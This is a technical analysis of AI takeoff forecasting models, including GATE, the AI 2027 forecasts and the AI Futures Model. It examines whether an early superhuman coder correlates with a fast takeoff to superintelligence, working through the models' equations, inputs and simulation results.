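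Epoch has a better case on economic growth. With both of these settings on and displaced workers unable to change tasks, output still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and by more than 30% around full automation. Epoch also points out that critics disagree about which way the model errs. Some AI researchers consider it too conservative because it has no software intelligence explosion and no general productivity growth.

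Two outside reviews on Epoch AI's website discuss GATE's investment mechanism. In *Comments from Ryan*, Greenblatt writes that, as far as he can tell, GATE does better than earlier takeoff models at representing how companies make money from automation and invest it in more chip factories. The economist Golub calls the assumptions about adjustment costs and the cost of AI models controversial, and asks for a clearer account of how running costs rise with model size. He adds that explicit equations at least give people something to argue about. The adjustment-cost assumptions matter for takeoff speed because they determine whether late investment can still add chips quickly.

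Epoch AI also warns in its guide to the online tool that the optimiser can fail for some settings, and advises users to change inputs slightly and see whether the results jump. The model moves in steps of one year, so small differences in takeoff duration mean little. It is least reliable near the end of takeoff. The planner stops training AI once all tasks are automated, although Epoch AI acknowledges that AI beyond human ability might be worth training.

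If real investors are more cautious than GATE's planner, the model's arrival date is probably too early, but its takeoff isn't necessarily too fast. Money and chips that investors hold back now remain available for a surge once automation becomes obvious. Raising AI spending from 0.2% to 24% of output, a 120-fold increase, would buy only about four times as many chips in a single year, given the model's starting values and steep adjustment costs. A surge lasting several years would buy far more. Cautious investors could therefore produce a late arrival with a comparatively fast takeoff, which would weaken the link between early arrival and speed.

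## The AI 2027 forecasts: arrival and takeoff simulated separately

The AI 2027 forecasts come from two separate simulations, unlike those of the Full Takeoff Model and *GATE*. One forecasts when a superhuman coder (SC) will arrive. The other starts from an SC and forecasts how long it will take to reach later milestones. Because each simulation runs without the other, their results can't show whether early arrival correlates with fast takeoff.

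### When a superhuman coder arrives

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two methods. The simpler one extrapolates METR's measurements of the longest coding tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. In early 2025, these were tasks that take people about 15 minutes. Lifland's median estimates are that a superhuman coder (SC) needs to handle tasks that take people 10 working years, and that the length doubles every 4.5 months. This requires about 16 doublings, or six years at a constant pace. He also gives a 45% probability that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, which would cut the six years to about three.

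The second method, which Lifland prefers, starts from the date when AI matches the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. It then adds time for difficulties that RE-Bench leaves out, such as large codebases and vague instructions.

Both methods first estimate how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, remain before the superhuman coder (SC) milestone. The simulation then raises the AI R&D uplift as AI approaches SC, so the later months of progress take less calendar time. In April 2025, Lifland's median SC date was August 2027 with the first method and December 2028 with the second.

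### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that an SC arrives in March 2027, as in the AI 2027 scenario. Between SC and artificial superintelligence (ASI), it places the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and then the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). A SIAR exceeds the best human researchers by twice as much as a SAR exceeds an automated version of the company's median researcher.

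The AI 2027 takeoff forecast estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or more computing power. It then assigns an AI R&D uplift to each milestone.

| Gap | Human-only time (median and 80% interval) | Uplift at start and end | Median calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 15% chance of zero, otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
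| SAR to SIAR | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

Most of these inputs are judgments. An SC would speed up coding about 100-fold, but researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for results, so Kokotajlo and Lifland put its uplift at 5. For the SAR, they got 417, 26 and 24 from three methods, thought the first was too high, and chose 25. The step to 250 relies on a survey of eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

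The simulation interpolates exponentially between the uplifts. If H is the human-only time, m₁ and m₂ are the uplifts at either end, and p is the fraction of the gap already crossed, then the uplift is m₁ × (m₂/m₁)^p. The calendar time is therefore

T = H × ∫₀¹ dp / [m₁ × (m₂/m₁)^p] = H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

For a human-only time of 4 years between SC and SAR, this gives 0.40 years. The 15% chance that the gap is zero lowers the median to about 0.34. For the other two gaps the formula gives 0.30 and 0.16 years, which match the published medians. (The published 80% interval for SAR to SIAR extends to 56 years. The formula gives about 6, which fits the forecast's own date range for SIAR, so the 56 is probably a misprint.)

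Each run adds up the three calendar times. The median date for ASI is April 2028, about a year after the SC, and the 80% interval runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

### No shared draw

Neither write-up describes an input that is drawn once and used in both simulations, or any other link between the two sets of inputs. The takeoff forecast assumes the same SC date throughout. Each forecast does correlate some of its own inputs. The arrival forecast draws the gaps after RE-Bench with a correlation of 0.7, and the takeoff forecast uses a correlation of 0.8 between two overlapping estimates of the research needed to reach a SAR.

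If runs from the two simulations are paired at random, the SC date and takeoff duration will be uncorrelated, apart from sampling noise. The random pairing guarantees this whether or not the two quantities are related, and neither simulation models their relationship.

The two forecasts use different values for some of the same quantities. The arrival forecast samples an SC's uplift from a distribution, which in Lifland's version has a median of 8.5 and an 80% interval of 2.5 to 40, while the takeoff forecast always uses 5. Towards the top of Lifland's range, an SC would speed up research more than the takeoff forecast's SAR, a more capable system. A footnote to the arrival forecast puts the first SC's research taste at about the 80th percentile of human researchers, while the takeoff forecast uses the 25th.

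We can roughly estimate the effect of sharing the uplift. Suppose an SC is 40 months away at the 2024 pace, which is close to the sum of Lifland's median gaps. Suppose also that software supplies half of progress and its uplift rises from 1.1 today to the value in the first column, that the human-only time from SC to SAR is 4 years, and that the SAR's uplift stays at 25.

| Uplift from an SC | Months until SC | Months from SC to SAR |
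|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 32 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 29 | 4.8 |
| 8.5 | 26 | 3.5 |

A higher uplift makes the SC arrive earlier and shortens the first stage of takeoff, so using the same draw of uplift in both simulations would raise the correlation. Uncertainty about uplift could matter even more in the later stages, since halving every uplift would double the length of takeoff. One method for estimating the SAR's uplift gave a 90% interval of 8 to 139, but the takeoff simulation omits this uncertainty.

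### What depends on March 2027

Some of the takeoff inputs would change if the SC arrived at another date. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that most barriers that could make a SAR infeasible in 2027 would also make an SC infeasible in 2027. An SC in 2027 would therefore be evidence that few such barriers exist, which favours a fast takeoff. This argument supports a correlation between early arrival and fast takeoff, but they apply it only to 2027. If the SC arrived in 2040, researchers might already have overcome the barriers, or might still face them.

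The 19-year estimate for SAR to SIAR also depends on the date. The authors assume that every doubling of cumulative research improves AI's research ability by a fixed factor. Let S be the research accumulated by the time AI matches the company's median researcher, and x the further human-only years needed to reach a SAR. Since the step from SAR to SIAR is twice as large, it needs twice as many doublings, and its human-only time is

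(S + x)³ / S² − (S + x)

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast sets S at about 10 years of research at the 2025 pace, partly because the SC arrives in March 2027. With x at 5, the result is 19 years, which takes 3.5 months at the forecast's uplifts. If the SC arrived later, more research would probably have accumulated by then, so S would be larger. If S were 20 and x still 5, the result would fall to 14 years, which would take 2.6 months. But if x also doubled, to 10, the result would rise to 37.5 years, which would take 7 months. A later arrival could therefore shorten or lengthen this part of takeoff, depending on whether x grows along with S.

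### Holding compute constant

The takeoff forecast assumes no growth in computing power after the superhuman coder (SC) arrives. Kokotajlo and Lifland wanted to isolate the effect of better software, and they list this assumption as a limitation.

Freezing compute at its March 2027 level removes two ways in which the arrival date could affect takeoff. First, compute may grow at different rates in different years. The arrival forecast halves compute growth from 2029, on the grounds that companies will struggle to keep increasing investment. A takeoff that starts in 2027 would therefore gain more from new chips each year than one that starts in 2032, which would link early arrival to fast takeoff. Second, a later takeoff would start with more chips already installed, which could make it faster.

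New chips would make little difference to a takeoff that lasts only a few months, but they could shorten a very slow one. At the upper end of the 80% interval for SIAR to ASI, humans would need a million years, and even with the assumed uplifts it would take about 1,700 years. Extra compute would eventually reduce that time, by an amount that depends on how fast compute was growing at that point. After what it called a shallow investigation, the AI Futures Project later attributed the old forecast's tendency towards very fast or very slow takeoffs mainly to its omission of compute growth.

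### Corrections to inputs that both forecasts needed

In May 2025 Lifland corrected how the arrival forecast handled diminishing returns. The original version assumed that software progress never gets harder to sustain, so a permanent uplift of 2 would double its growth rate forever. The correction delayed the median SC date by 13 months with the first method and 8 months with the second. This and smaller changes moved the medians to February 2029 and March 2030.

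The takeoff forecast had included diminishing returns from the start, so the two April simulations used different assumptions about how research works. The AI Futures Project later calculated that, even with diminishing returns, each doubling of uplift in the takeoff forecast took only about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If each run used the same sampled strength of diminishing returns in both simulations, runs in which research gets harder quickly would have a later SC and a slower takeoff. The May correction changed only the arrival dates, because nothing connected them to takeoff.

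In December 2025 the project added a note about an error in how the arrival forecast interpolated uplift. The code was meant to interpolate the uplift minus 1, which is the part due to AI, but it interpolated the whole uplift. With a present uplift of 1.1 and an SC uplift of 8.5, the halfway value was 3.06 when it should have been 1.87. This made the median SC date about nine months too early.

The same choice barely affects takeoff, where uplift is already well above 1. Interpolating the uplift minus 1 would lengthen a 4-year human-only gap between SC and SAR from 4.8 to 4.9 calendar months. The uplift from AI before SC therefore mainly moves the arrival date, while the SC's own uplift moves both arrival and takeoff, so the two inputs contribute very differently to the correlation.

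Outside critics concentrated on arrival. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes a few mistakes that the blogger titotal found but disputes most of the criticism. *Comments on AI 2027* includes an objection more relevant to takeoff. It calls the forecast of compute and algorithmic progress after 2028 implausible because the forecast assumes that both keep growing exponentially at half their earlier rates. If growth slowed more than that, an SC that had not arrived by 2028 would arrive even later, and new chips would speed up its takeoff less. Late arrival would then correlate with slow takeoff, which the takeoff forecast cannot show because it holds compute constant.

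The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated both arrival and takeoff. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* reports that FutureSearch's median SC date with the second method was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. FutureSearch also expected a slower takeoff, with medians of 0.55 years from SC to SAR and 1 year from SAR to SIAR. Its human-only estimate for the second of these gaps was shorter than Kokotajlo and Lifland's, at 11.5 years compared with 19, so it must have expected much less uplift from AI. A cautious forecaster might give later dates and longer durations for everything, so these differences between forecasters don't show how arrival date and takeoff speed would vary together in any one forecaster's simulation.

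### Multiplying the two probabilities

Multiplying the probability that an SC arrives early by the probability that takeoff is fast gives the chance of both only if takeoff speed doesn't depend on arrival date. In an invented example, if the chance of early arrival is 30% and the chance of fast takeoff, averaged over all arrival dates, is 40%, the product is 12%.

| Link | Early arrivals that are fast | Chance of early and fast | Late arrivals that are fast |
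|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 12% | 40% |
| Early goes with fast | 70% | 21% | 27% |
| Early goes with slow | 20% | 6% | 49% |

Multiplying 30% by 40% gives 12%, which is slightly more than half the true chance of an early and fast outcome in the second row and twice the true chance in the third.

However, Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff probabilities are for an SC that arrives in March 2027, not averages over all dates. Multiplying one of them by the probability that an SC arrives around then is valid even if arrival and takeoff are linked, provided the takeoff probability is right for that date.

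The error comes from applying the takeoff probabilities for early arrivals to later ones. In the second row, 70% of early arrivals have a fast takeoff. Using that figure for every date would give a 49% chance of a late arrival with a fast takeoff, instead of the correct 19%.

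## The AI Futures Model: how it works and what its simulations report

Each run of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model simulates the whole path from today's AI to superintelligence, keeping the same inputs throughout. The run's arrival date and takeoff duration therefore come from the same set of inputs, unlike those in the AI 2027 forecasts.

The same equations apply throughout a run, but different parts of them matter at different times. The project describes three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until it reaches the Automated Coder (AC) milestone. In the second, its research taste catches up with the best human researcher's, which makes it a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself until it becomes artificial superintelligence (ASI).

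### Better software speeds up research

The announcement also appeared on a forum, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), and Kwa summarised the model's equations in a comment there. Three of them form a loop:

E = C × S

R = T × X

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

E is effective compute, C is training compute and S is software efficiency. R is research effort, as in the shared equation for software progress. It is the product of research taste T and experiment throughput X, the rate at which the project completes experiments. Higher effective compute makes AI better at coding, which raises X, and at choosing experiments, which raises T. The extra research effort then raises S.

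Because taste multiplies throughput, doubling the project's taste has the same effect as doubling its throughput. Throughput combines coding labour with computing power:

X = (α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the compute available for experiments, raised to the power 0.65. L is coding labour, raised to a power of about 0.5 to penalise parallel work. The median estimate of ρ is −0.155, so labour and compute are mild complements. The weight α determines how much coding labour could achieve without more compute. The value of α is very uncertain, and the project's 90% interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201.

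### Stage 1: automating coding

The model uses METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete, only to estimate how much effective compute an AC requires. The modelers convert the trend in time horizons over calendar time into a trend over effective compute, then extend it until it reaches the horizon they think an AC needs. Lifland estimates that horizon at about 130 years of human work. Kwa calls a horizon that long "complete overkill" for the point where experiments and taste become the bottleneck.

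The forecast depends as much on the shape of the trend as on its end point. The project's central assumption is that each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the last, because AI that outperforms people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. METR notes that changing only the input for this effect can move the AC date from 2028 to 2049.

Once the AC requirement is set, the automated share of coding tasks rises along an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of effective compute increases. The modelers choose the curve so that it matches their estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today and reaches 100% at the AC requirement. They combine coding tasks using the elasticity formula with a default exponent of −2, which implies a stronger bottleneck than Davidson's −0.5.

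Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for 90% of coding tasks and human coders move to the remaining 10%. Total coding labour then rises about 32-fold, compared with 1,000-fold at Davidson's exponent. The penalty for parallel work reduces the 32-fold gain to 5.6-fold. If α is set so that unlimited coding labour would speed up research tenfold, experiment throughput rises only 1.6-fold. Across the project's interval for that maximum speedup, the increase in throughput ranges from 1.2-fold to 2.5-fold.

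Automating most coding gives a modest speed-up in the AI Futures Model. The AI 2027 arrival forecast had much larger speed-ups before the superhuman coder (SC). At median inputs, the new model's SC date is five years later than the old one's, and the smaller speed-ups account for about two of those years. The other three come in roughly equal parts from revised inputs, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and treating experiment compute as a limit on research.

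### Stage 2: automating research taste

The model measures taste by the value a researcher gets from each experiment. A median researcher has a taste of 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has a taste of 3.7. AI's position in this distribution rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles, and the value it gets from each experiment rises exponentially with that position.

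AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the project's overall taste is the average across all researchers, human and AI. If the scale follows the bell curve that Kwa describes, AI with the taste of a median researcher raises this average by only about 12%, while AI with the taste of the best researcher raises it about 3.4-fold because it then makes nearly every decision.

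The speed of stage 2 depends on how good the AI's research taste is when the AC arrives, how fast that taste improves, and how much automated coding speeds up experiments. A project whose AI writes excellent code but chooses experiments poorly can therefore reach the AC milestone early and still take years to reach SAR.

### Stage 3: when better taste makes progress accelerate

After SAR, more coding labour adds less and less because experiments are short of compute. The fastest takeoffs in the simulations usually come from what the project calls a taste-only singularity, in which progress accelerates through better research taste alone. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* describes an automated researcher, initially as good as the best human, that doubles its own taste. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, progress accelerates until conditions change.

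This happens when m exceeds β, the condition given earlier. With compute and throughput held constant, m is the number of times taste doubles with each doubling of effective compute, so AI's taste must improve faster than ideas get harder to find.

The project expresses the result as b, the length of each doubling of AI R&D uplift relative to the one before it. In this case uplift rises in proportion to taste. Since T is proportional to S^m, its growth rate is m times that of S, which makes it proportional to T^(1−β/m). When taste has doubled, the next doubling therefore takes

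b = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long. If m equals β, b is 1 and doublings take equal time. If m is much larger than β, b approaches 0.5, its minimum in the model.

For Lifland's median inputs, the AI Futures Project calculates b as 2^((0.315/0.248) − 1), or about 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Comparing the two formulas gives β = 0.315 and m = 0.248. (Doublings of software efficiency lengthen by only about 5%, because a doubling of taste requires about four of them.)

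At this value of m, AI needs about 2.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute to go from the median researcher's taste to the best researcher's. AI's taste would have to improve about 27% faster per doubling of compute for taste alone to accelerate progress, and 2.6 times as fast to bring b down to 0.7. The median case is therefore fairly close to the threshold for acceleration but far from the sharp acceleration in AI 2027.

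### How much evidence supports the estimate of b

The modelers estimated b from the advantage of top researchers over median ones, the rate at which AI's research taste improves, and the rate at which ideas get harder to find. They based the rate of taste improvement on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. Research taste may improve at a different rate from those abilities, so this is probably the weakest part of the estimate.

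Kwa questions whether taste keeps rising exponentially far beyond the human range. On the model's scale, someone nine standard deviations above the median would have experiment ideas about 50 times as valuable as a median researcher's. One of the modelers replied that the full model has upper limits on taste, so the rise is slower than exponential in practice. A survey of 12 people roughly supported the exponential shape within the human range, but it provides little evidence about AI beyond it.

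Another commenter objects to treating taste as a general ability that grows with effective compute. The commenter argues that researchers learn which experiments are worth running from the results of earlier ones, and that this knowledge goes out of date as the field moves on. If so, AI that gets better at choosing experiments would still need to run enough of them to keep its judgment current. A shortage of experiment compute would then slow the growth of taste as well as throughput, and fewer simulations would accelerate through taste alone.

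### Arrival and takeoff, before and after adjustment

Lifland and Kokotajlo each chose their own inputs. They then adjusted the results for what they thought the model left out, so each has two forecasts. These are Lifland's:

| | Model output | Adjusted view |
|---|---|---|
| Median AC date | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| 90th percentile for AC date | 2062 | 2085 |
| AC to ASI in under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
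| AC to ASI in under 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| Median time from AC to ASI | 5 years | 2 years |

The first four rows are from the announcement, and the medians in the last row are from Kwa's summary.

Lifland moved arrival later mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He made takeoff faster because the model omits automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and because he expects projects with plentiful AI labour to switch to research that needs less compute. These changes matter most in runs without a taste-only singularity, and he thinks many of those runs would still reach ASI within three years.

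He adjusted arrival to be later but takeoff to be faster. We can't infer from this whether he expects a weaker correlation, because he adjusted each distribution separately. With a 50% chance of an AC by mid-2032 and a 60% chance of a takeoff under three years, the chance of both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, and would be 30% if arrival and takeoff were independent.

With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model's median AC date is late 2029 and its median SAR date is 2030. In the forum version he moves both medians back by a year, but in the blog version he leaves them unchanged and widens the uncertainty on both sides. The AI Futures Project moved its timelines earlier again in its first update of 2026. For takeoff, Kokotajlo shifts some probability from slow to fast outcomes, and Kwa gives Kokotajlo's adjusted median time from AC to ASI as 1.5 years. Kokotajlo says he trusts the model less on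 takeoff speeds than on timelines, and he expects arguments about how to model takeoff to matter more in the near future than better estimates of the inputs.

The end of takeoff is also less well defined than its start. The model mainly simulates AI's ability to do AI research, and the project describes its conversion of that ability into general capabilities as very rough. An error in the conversion would change the time to ASI but not the AC date. If the error varied between runs, it would add scatter to takeoff durations.

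### How b relates to takeoff duration

In 38% of runs with Lifland's inputs b is below 1, so taste alone would make progress accelerate. In 17% it is below 0.7, the rounded value for the AI 2027 takeoff model at median inputs. (That model used two different strengths of diminishing returns at different points, which imply values of 0.64 and 0.78.)

But b describes only how doubling times change, not how long they are, so the following table gives the times needed for 4 and for 10 doublings of uplift as multiples of the time the first doubling takes.

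| b | 4 doublings | 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 5.4 | 26 |

If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 3.2 years at a b of 0.7. If the first takes two months, ten take only 1.7 years even at a b of 1, where progress doesn't accelerate. The value of b matters less over fewer doublings. Raising it from 0.7 to 1.2 multiplies the time for ten doublings by eight, but only roughly doubles the time for four. The step from the best human researcher to a superintelligent AI researcher takes just under four doublings of taste on the model's exponential scale.

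The calculation of b also omits compute growth, which the full simulation includes. New chips allow larger training runs and more experiments, and automated coding still helps a little, so a simulation with a b of 1.2 can go much faster than the table suggests. The project says takeoff is faster in the new model than in the AI 2027 model at similar values of b.

In 38% of the AI Futures Model's runs, the time from SC to ASI is no longer than the AI 2027 model's median of about one year. The share of runs with b below 1 is also 38%, but that is a separate result. Since only 17% of runs have b below 0.7, at least 21% of all runs have a takeoff this fast with b of 0.7 or higher, which is more than half of the fast runs.

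### The rise from 17% to 35%

The share of runs with a b below 0.7 rises from 17% to 35% among those that reach SC in 2027. The project attributes this increase partly to inputs that affect progress both before and after SC, and partly to correlations it imposed between inputs.

Runs that reach SC in 2027 are about twice as likely as the average run to accelerate sharply, with a b below 0.7. Runs with a b below 0.7 are about 2.6 times as likely as other runs to reach SC in 2027. Still, 65% of the 2027 runs have a b of 0.7 or more.

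Comparing the 2027 runs with all runs slightly understates the contrast, because the full set includes the 2027 runs. About 9% of runs reach SC before the older model's median date, which was around 2027. If the 2027 runs make up 5% to 10% of the total, 15% to 16% of the other runs have a b below 0.7.

To estimate a correlation coefficient from these percentages, we have to assume how the SC date and b are related in the other years. If their ranks are related as in a bivariate normal distribution, and the 2027 runs are the earliest 5% to 10%, a correlation of about 0.3 between the underlying normal variables would produce the rise from 17% to 35%. If the relationship is strong only among very early runs, the correlation across all runs would be lower.

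Even that figure would describe the link between SC date and b, not takeoff duration, and the effect on duration could be much smaller. If every run with a b below 0.7 got from SC to ASI within AI 2027's median time, about 25% of the remaining runs would have to do so too for the overall share to be 38%. If these rates also held among the 2027 runs, the share of those runs with fast takeoffs would be 0.35 × 100% + 0.65 × 25%, or about 51%.

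So doubling the share of runs with very low b might raise the share of fast takeoffs only from 38% to 51%. If the rates don't depend on the arrival date, the change in b's distribution around 0.7 could contribute no more than this. But the rates may well depend on it, because early runs could have shorter first doublings or faster growth in compute. The share of fast takeoffs would then rise by more.

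The choice of milestone could also exaggerate the link. The comparison selects runs by when they reach SC, but the project's main measure of takeoff starts at AC, which comes first because it has a lower efficiency requirement. A run that reaches SC in 2027 has already gone from AC to SC, and the rapid improvement in taste that lowers b would help it do so quickly. Selecting runs that reach AC in 2027 might therefore give a figure below 35%. This overlap is a partial version of the one in Davidson's simulations.

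### Takeoff durations at particular dates

The announcement gives neither a correlation coefficient nor takeoff durations by arrival year, and refers readers to a separate results analysis for more about the correlation. The forum discussion contains a few pairs of dates from single runs. Kwa noticed that changing how quickly time horizons grow also changed the length of takeoff. Takeoff from AC to ASI took 2.7 years when each doubling of the horizon took 0.9 times as long as the last, and more than four years when every doubling took the same time.

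In reply, one of the modelers varied the time-horizon inputs in different ways to produce similar AC dates:

| Inputs changed | AC | ASI | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio between successive horizon doublings raised to 0.99 | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Present doubling time raised to 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| AC horizon requirement at its maximum, ratio raised to 0.95 | July 2038 | August 2042 | 4 years 1 month |
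| Same as previous row, with present doubling time raised to 6 months | August 2040 | November 2044 | 4 years 3 months |

Takeoff is slightly slower in runs where AC arrives later. Runs that reach AC within a month of each other take equally long to get from AC to ASI, regardless of which input caused the delay. The modeler concluded that the time-horizon inputs affect takeoff mainly by changing when it starts.

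These pairs cannot replace a scatter plot, because all four arrivals fall within about two years of each other and the modeler did not change the taste inputs. In a Monte Carlo simulation those inputs also vary, and takeoffs that start in the same month can last from months to decades.

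## The AI Futures Model: which inputs link early arrival to fast takeoff, and a doubt about the link

The AI Futures Project gives two reasons why early arrival goes with fast takeoff in its model. The first is that some inputs matter both before and after the superhuman coder (SC) milestone, which follows from the model's equations. The second is that the project imposed correlations between improvement in coding and improvement in research taste, which was a judgment about how to draw the inputs. The December announcement doesn't separate their effects. It doesn't name the shared inputs, give values for the correlations or report a simulation without those correlations.

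Kwa's notes on the project's sensitivity analysis, in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, list the inputs that matter most for the date of the Automated Coder (AC) and, separately, for the time from AC to artificial superintelligence (ASI). The table adds the direction of each effect, which follows from the equations. Effects marked "inferred" rest on the equations alone.

| Input | Change | AC date | Takeoff from AC to ASI |
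|---|---|---|---|
| Present doubling time of the time horizon | Shorter | Much earlier | Slightly shorter |
| Length of each horizon doubling relative to the last | Lower | Much earlier | Slightly shorter |
| Horizon that an AC needs | Lower | Much earlier | Slightly shorter |
| Taste slope, the gain in taste as effective compute grows | Steeper | Almost unchanged (inferred) | Much shorter |
| Research taste of the first AC | Better | Slightly earlier (inferred) | Shorter |
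| Software growth rate in 2024 | Higher | Almost unchanged (inferred) | Shorter |
| Speed-up from unlimited coding labour | Larger | Somewhat earlier (inferred) | Shorter |
| β, how quickly ideas get harder to find | Lower | Earlier (inferred) | Shorter (inferred) |
| Future compute growth | Faster | Earlier (inferred) | Shorter (inferred) |

### The time-horizon inputs mostly move the date

The three time-horizon inputs at the top of the table affect only how much effective compute an AC requires, but they can move the AC date by many years. Replacing Kokotajlo's accelerating horizon trend with a constant doubling time, while keeping his other inputs unchanged, delays the AC by five years, to 2034. If the constant doubling time is about four months, the AC arrives in 2030 instead.

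Their effect on takeoff is much smaller. In the single runs from the forum discussion, takeoff lengthened from 2.7 years to just over four as the AC date moved to 2040. If the AC arrived around 2030 in the 2.7-year run, each year of delay added about two months to takeoff. The modeler who ran the tests attributed this to slower compute growth in later years, but noted that a higher AC requirement also stretches out the curve of coding automation, which could change how efficiently AI codes when takeoff begins. The modeler guessed that compute growth matters more but had not checked.

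Two months per year is a small effect compared with the spread of takeoff durations. In Lifland's runs, about a quarter of takeoffs last less than a year and half last more than five years. Delaying the AC by a decade would lengthen takeoff by less than two years.

### The taste slope mostly moves takeoff

The taste slope has the strongest effect on the time from AC to ASI, but it should barely affect the AC date, because AI whose taste is no better than a median researcher's adds little to the project's average taste.

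A steeper slope could even delay the AC slightly. The modelers set the taste of the first AC directly, and the slope then determines taste at every other level of effective compute. If taste at the AC milestone is held fixed, a steeper slope means that AI had worse taste before reaching it.

This choice of anchor affects the correlation. If the modelers had instead tied taste to a fixed level of effective compute, an AC that required more effective compute would arrive later but with better taste. With Lifland's December inputs, a first AC that would otherwise have median taste would arrive with the best researcher's taste if its requirement were about 2.3 OOMs higher. It would then skip the model's second stage, so late arrival would go with a shorter takeoff. In the four-input example, the sign of the correlation likewise depended on which end of the gap the modeler held fixed.

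### How much the imposed correlation could explain

The inputs that most affect the arrival date are therefore not the ones that most affect takeoff. If the modelers drew them independently, the time-horizon inputs would mostly spread out the dates and the taste slope would mostly spread out the takeoff durations, which would pull the correlation towards zero. Correlating the draws links the largest source of variation in the dates to the largest source of variation in the durations.

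A moderate correlation imposed between the coding inputs and the taste slope could account for the whole published link between AC date and b, the measure of how sharply progress accelerates. Suppose the coding inputs account for 60% of the variance in AC dates, and the taste slope accounts for 60% of the variance in b. A correlation of c between the coding inputs and the taste slope then contributes √(0.6 × 0.6) × c, or 0.6c, to the correlation between AC date and b. If c is 0.5, the contribution is 0.3, about as large as the link implied by the rise from 17% to 35% in the share of sharply accelerating runs. The 60% shares and the value of c are invented for illustration.

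The modelers have an argument for imposing a correlation between coding and research taste. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead, who joined Lifland and Kokotajlo as a forecaster, writes that if human-level research taste is closer than he had thought, human-level coding probably is too. He cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. Kwa suggests that coding and taste may be two ends of one spectrum, from small tasks to large ones. If he is right, drawing the two independently would be a mistake.

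AI's coding ability and its judgment about experiments might also improve at different rates. A commenter on the December post doubts that reinforcement learning in one area improves AI much in others, citing chess. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a chess rating of 1033 on one leaderboard of language models, while an ordinary club player might have 1500. Developers can check code automatically, but it takes much longer to find out whether a research direction was good. Training could therefore make AI an excellent coder well before it becomes a good judge of experiments, in which case the AC would arrive early without a fast takeoff.

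### Inputs that act before and after the milestone

The project's other explanation is that some inputs strengthen automation both before and after the AC. The speed-up from unlimited coding labour fits this explanation best. It is the ceiling on how much coding automation can help, and a higher ceiling makes partial automation more useful before the AC and full automation more useful after it. But the effect is much larger after the AC. When AI does 90% of coding tasks, the highest ceiling in the project's interval gives only about twice the experiment throughput of the lowest. Once AI can do all the coding, the ceiling itself becomes the limit, and the highest is about 100 times the lowest. Uncertainty about the ceiling therefore probably spreads out takeoff durations much more than AC dates.

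The experiment-compute bottleneck is harder to classify. Kwa's notes list the slowdown from having a tenth as much experiment compute as one of the inputs that can lengthen takeoff. If research depends heavily on compute, automated coding helps less, but new chips help more. Whether the bottleneck shifts arrival and takeoff in the same direction therefore depends on how fast the project adds chips at each stage.

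The rate at which ideas get harder to find, β, is a stronger candidate. Most of the progress towards human-level AI in the project's simulations comes from software, so a high β should delay the AC. During takeoff, β also helps determine b. At Lifland's December inputs, lowering β from 0.315 to 0.25 would reduce b from 1.2 to 1.0, so each doubling of uplift would no longer take longer than the one before.

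Today's software growth rate affects takeoff speed, but the model's calibration removes most of its effect on arrival, so it does little to link the two. If software has been improving faster than the modelers thought, each past doubling of the time horizon used more effective compute, so the AC requirement is higher. Effective compute also grows faster, which roughly offsets the higher requirement. Takeoff is still faster, because more productive research speeds up progress towards ASI.

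Compute growth can produce a positive correlation even if every run uses the same compute projection, because a run that reaches the AC late for any reason begins its takeoff when chips are accumulating more slowly. This effect doesn't depend on how the modelers draw the inputs, but it is probably weak, given the two months per year estimated above.

### METR's model without research taste

Kwa's simpler model for METR, from February 2026, helps to test whether taste matters for arrival. It has 8 parameters and leaves out both research taste and time horizons. Its research effort is

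R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

L is human labour, f is the share of AI R&D tasks AI can do, C is compute, and α and ζ are the returns to labour and compute. People work only on tasks AI can't do, so automating 90% of tasks multiplies labour by ten.

Kwa's model, which leaves out taste, gives a median date in 2032 for 99% automation of AI R&D. That is fairly close to the larger model's late-2030 median for the AC at Lifland's inputs, which supports the inference that taste mainly affects what happens after arrival. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the milestones differ and Kwa chose conservative assumptions.

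Kwa's sensitivity analysis is also relevant to the bottleneck inputs. The relative importance of labour and compute has only a modest effect on his arrival date, because both are growing quickly. β matters more, but even a value of 0.9, near the top of his range, moves the median date only to 2034.

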